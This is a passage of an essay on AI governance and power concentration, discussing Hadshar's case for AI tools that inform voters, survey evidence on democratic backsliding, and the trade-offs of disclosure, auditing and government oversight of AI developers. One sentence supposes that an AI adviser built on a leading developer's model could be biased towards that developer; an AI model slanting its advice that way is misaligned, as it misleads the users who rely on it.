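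A strong party can concentrate power by capturing the legislature, as in Hungary, and a popular president can do it by appealing directly to voters to bypass other institutions, as in Venezuela. Both routes need a majority. Hadshar argues that if people correctly understood their own interests, they would withhold their support unless concentrated power really did benefit them. Courts and legislatures would also resist more firmly, because they respond to public opinion. Some tools, such as software that helps journalists search public records, would work even if few people used them, and people can build them without waiting for a new law.

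Hadshar calls this a half-hour sketch and deliberately made it one-sided. Hadshar concedes that an executive might become strong enough to ignore public opinion, or might collude with powerful companies, but asks why well-informed people would not have foreseen this and organised against it.

The Metaketa field trials detected no effect on votes, which is one reason for doubt, though a good AI adviser might do better than a leaflet. The result in *Democracy in America?* (2020) is more troubling. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates. The descriptions made clear which candidates would undermine democratic rules, but only a small fraction of voters abandoned a candidate for that reason when it meant giving up their party or preferred policies. The rest had the information but cared more about something else, and may even have judged their short-term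 interests correctly.

Hadshar also argues that such tools would survive if governments and AI companies turned hostile, which makes them a useful addition to laws and company policies. This holds for tools that run on open models, but a tool built on a leading developer's model could be biased towards that developer, as Hadshar fears AI advisers could be. Better understanding probably helps most early on, while a majority can still win an election and courts can still expect to be obeyed.

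### The costs of oversight

Disclosure can expose secrets that criminals or foreign governments could use. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the originals for five years. This is sensible, but a developer can easily hide an embarrassing fact by claiming that it is dangerous to publish. Illinois partly addresses this problem, because its auditors will see the unredacted documents. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their notes, which protects its secrets but makes it harder for an auditor to prove a disputed finding later. The public often needs to know that a safeguard failed and for how long, but not how to defeat it.

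Wider access to advanced AI can aid misuse. If a legislature has the strongest models, its staff could leak them or use them against political opponents. The legislature can reduce this risk by using models through a monitored service instead of holding copies, but whoever monitors the service can then see what the investigators are looking for. This is a good reason to choose a monitor who answers to neither the developer nor the executive, and to let a court decide who may read the logs.

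Government oversight of AI can concentrate power in the government. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force behind the White House deadlines, according to Stan. One rationale for this choice is that intelligence officials know how to protect secrets and assess foreign threats. But they also work for the executive, which may want to use the same models for surveillance. If developers needed these officials' approval to release a model, the officials could favour those who gave the government what it wanted. Leaving oversight to the companies would avoid this problem, but the companies would then be judging themselves.

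Dividing the work among several bodies limits both dangers, provided they don't all have to agree. If a state agency, an independent auditor, a legislative committee and a federal regulator can each inspect a developer, only one of them has to notice an abuse. But if all four had to approve a remedy, they would often block a justified one. Letting any one of them ask a court for a temporary halt would be better. The court could lift the halt within days if the alarm was false. Otherwise, a single body could stop a developer for months on suspicion alone, and might be tempted to abuse that power.
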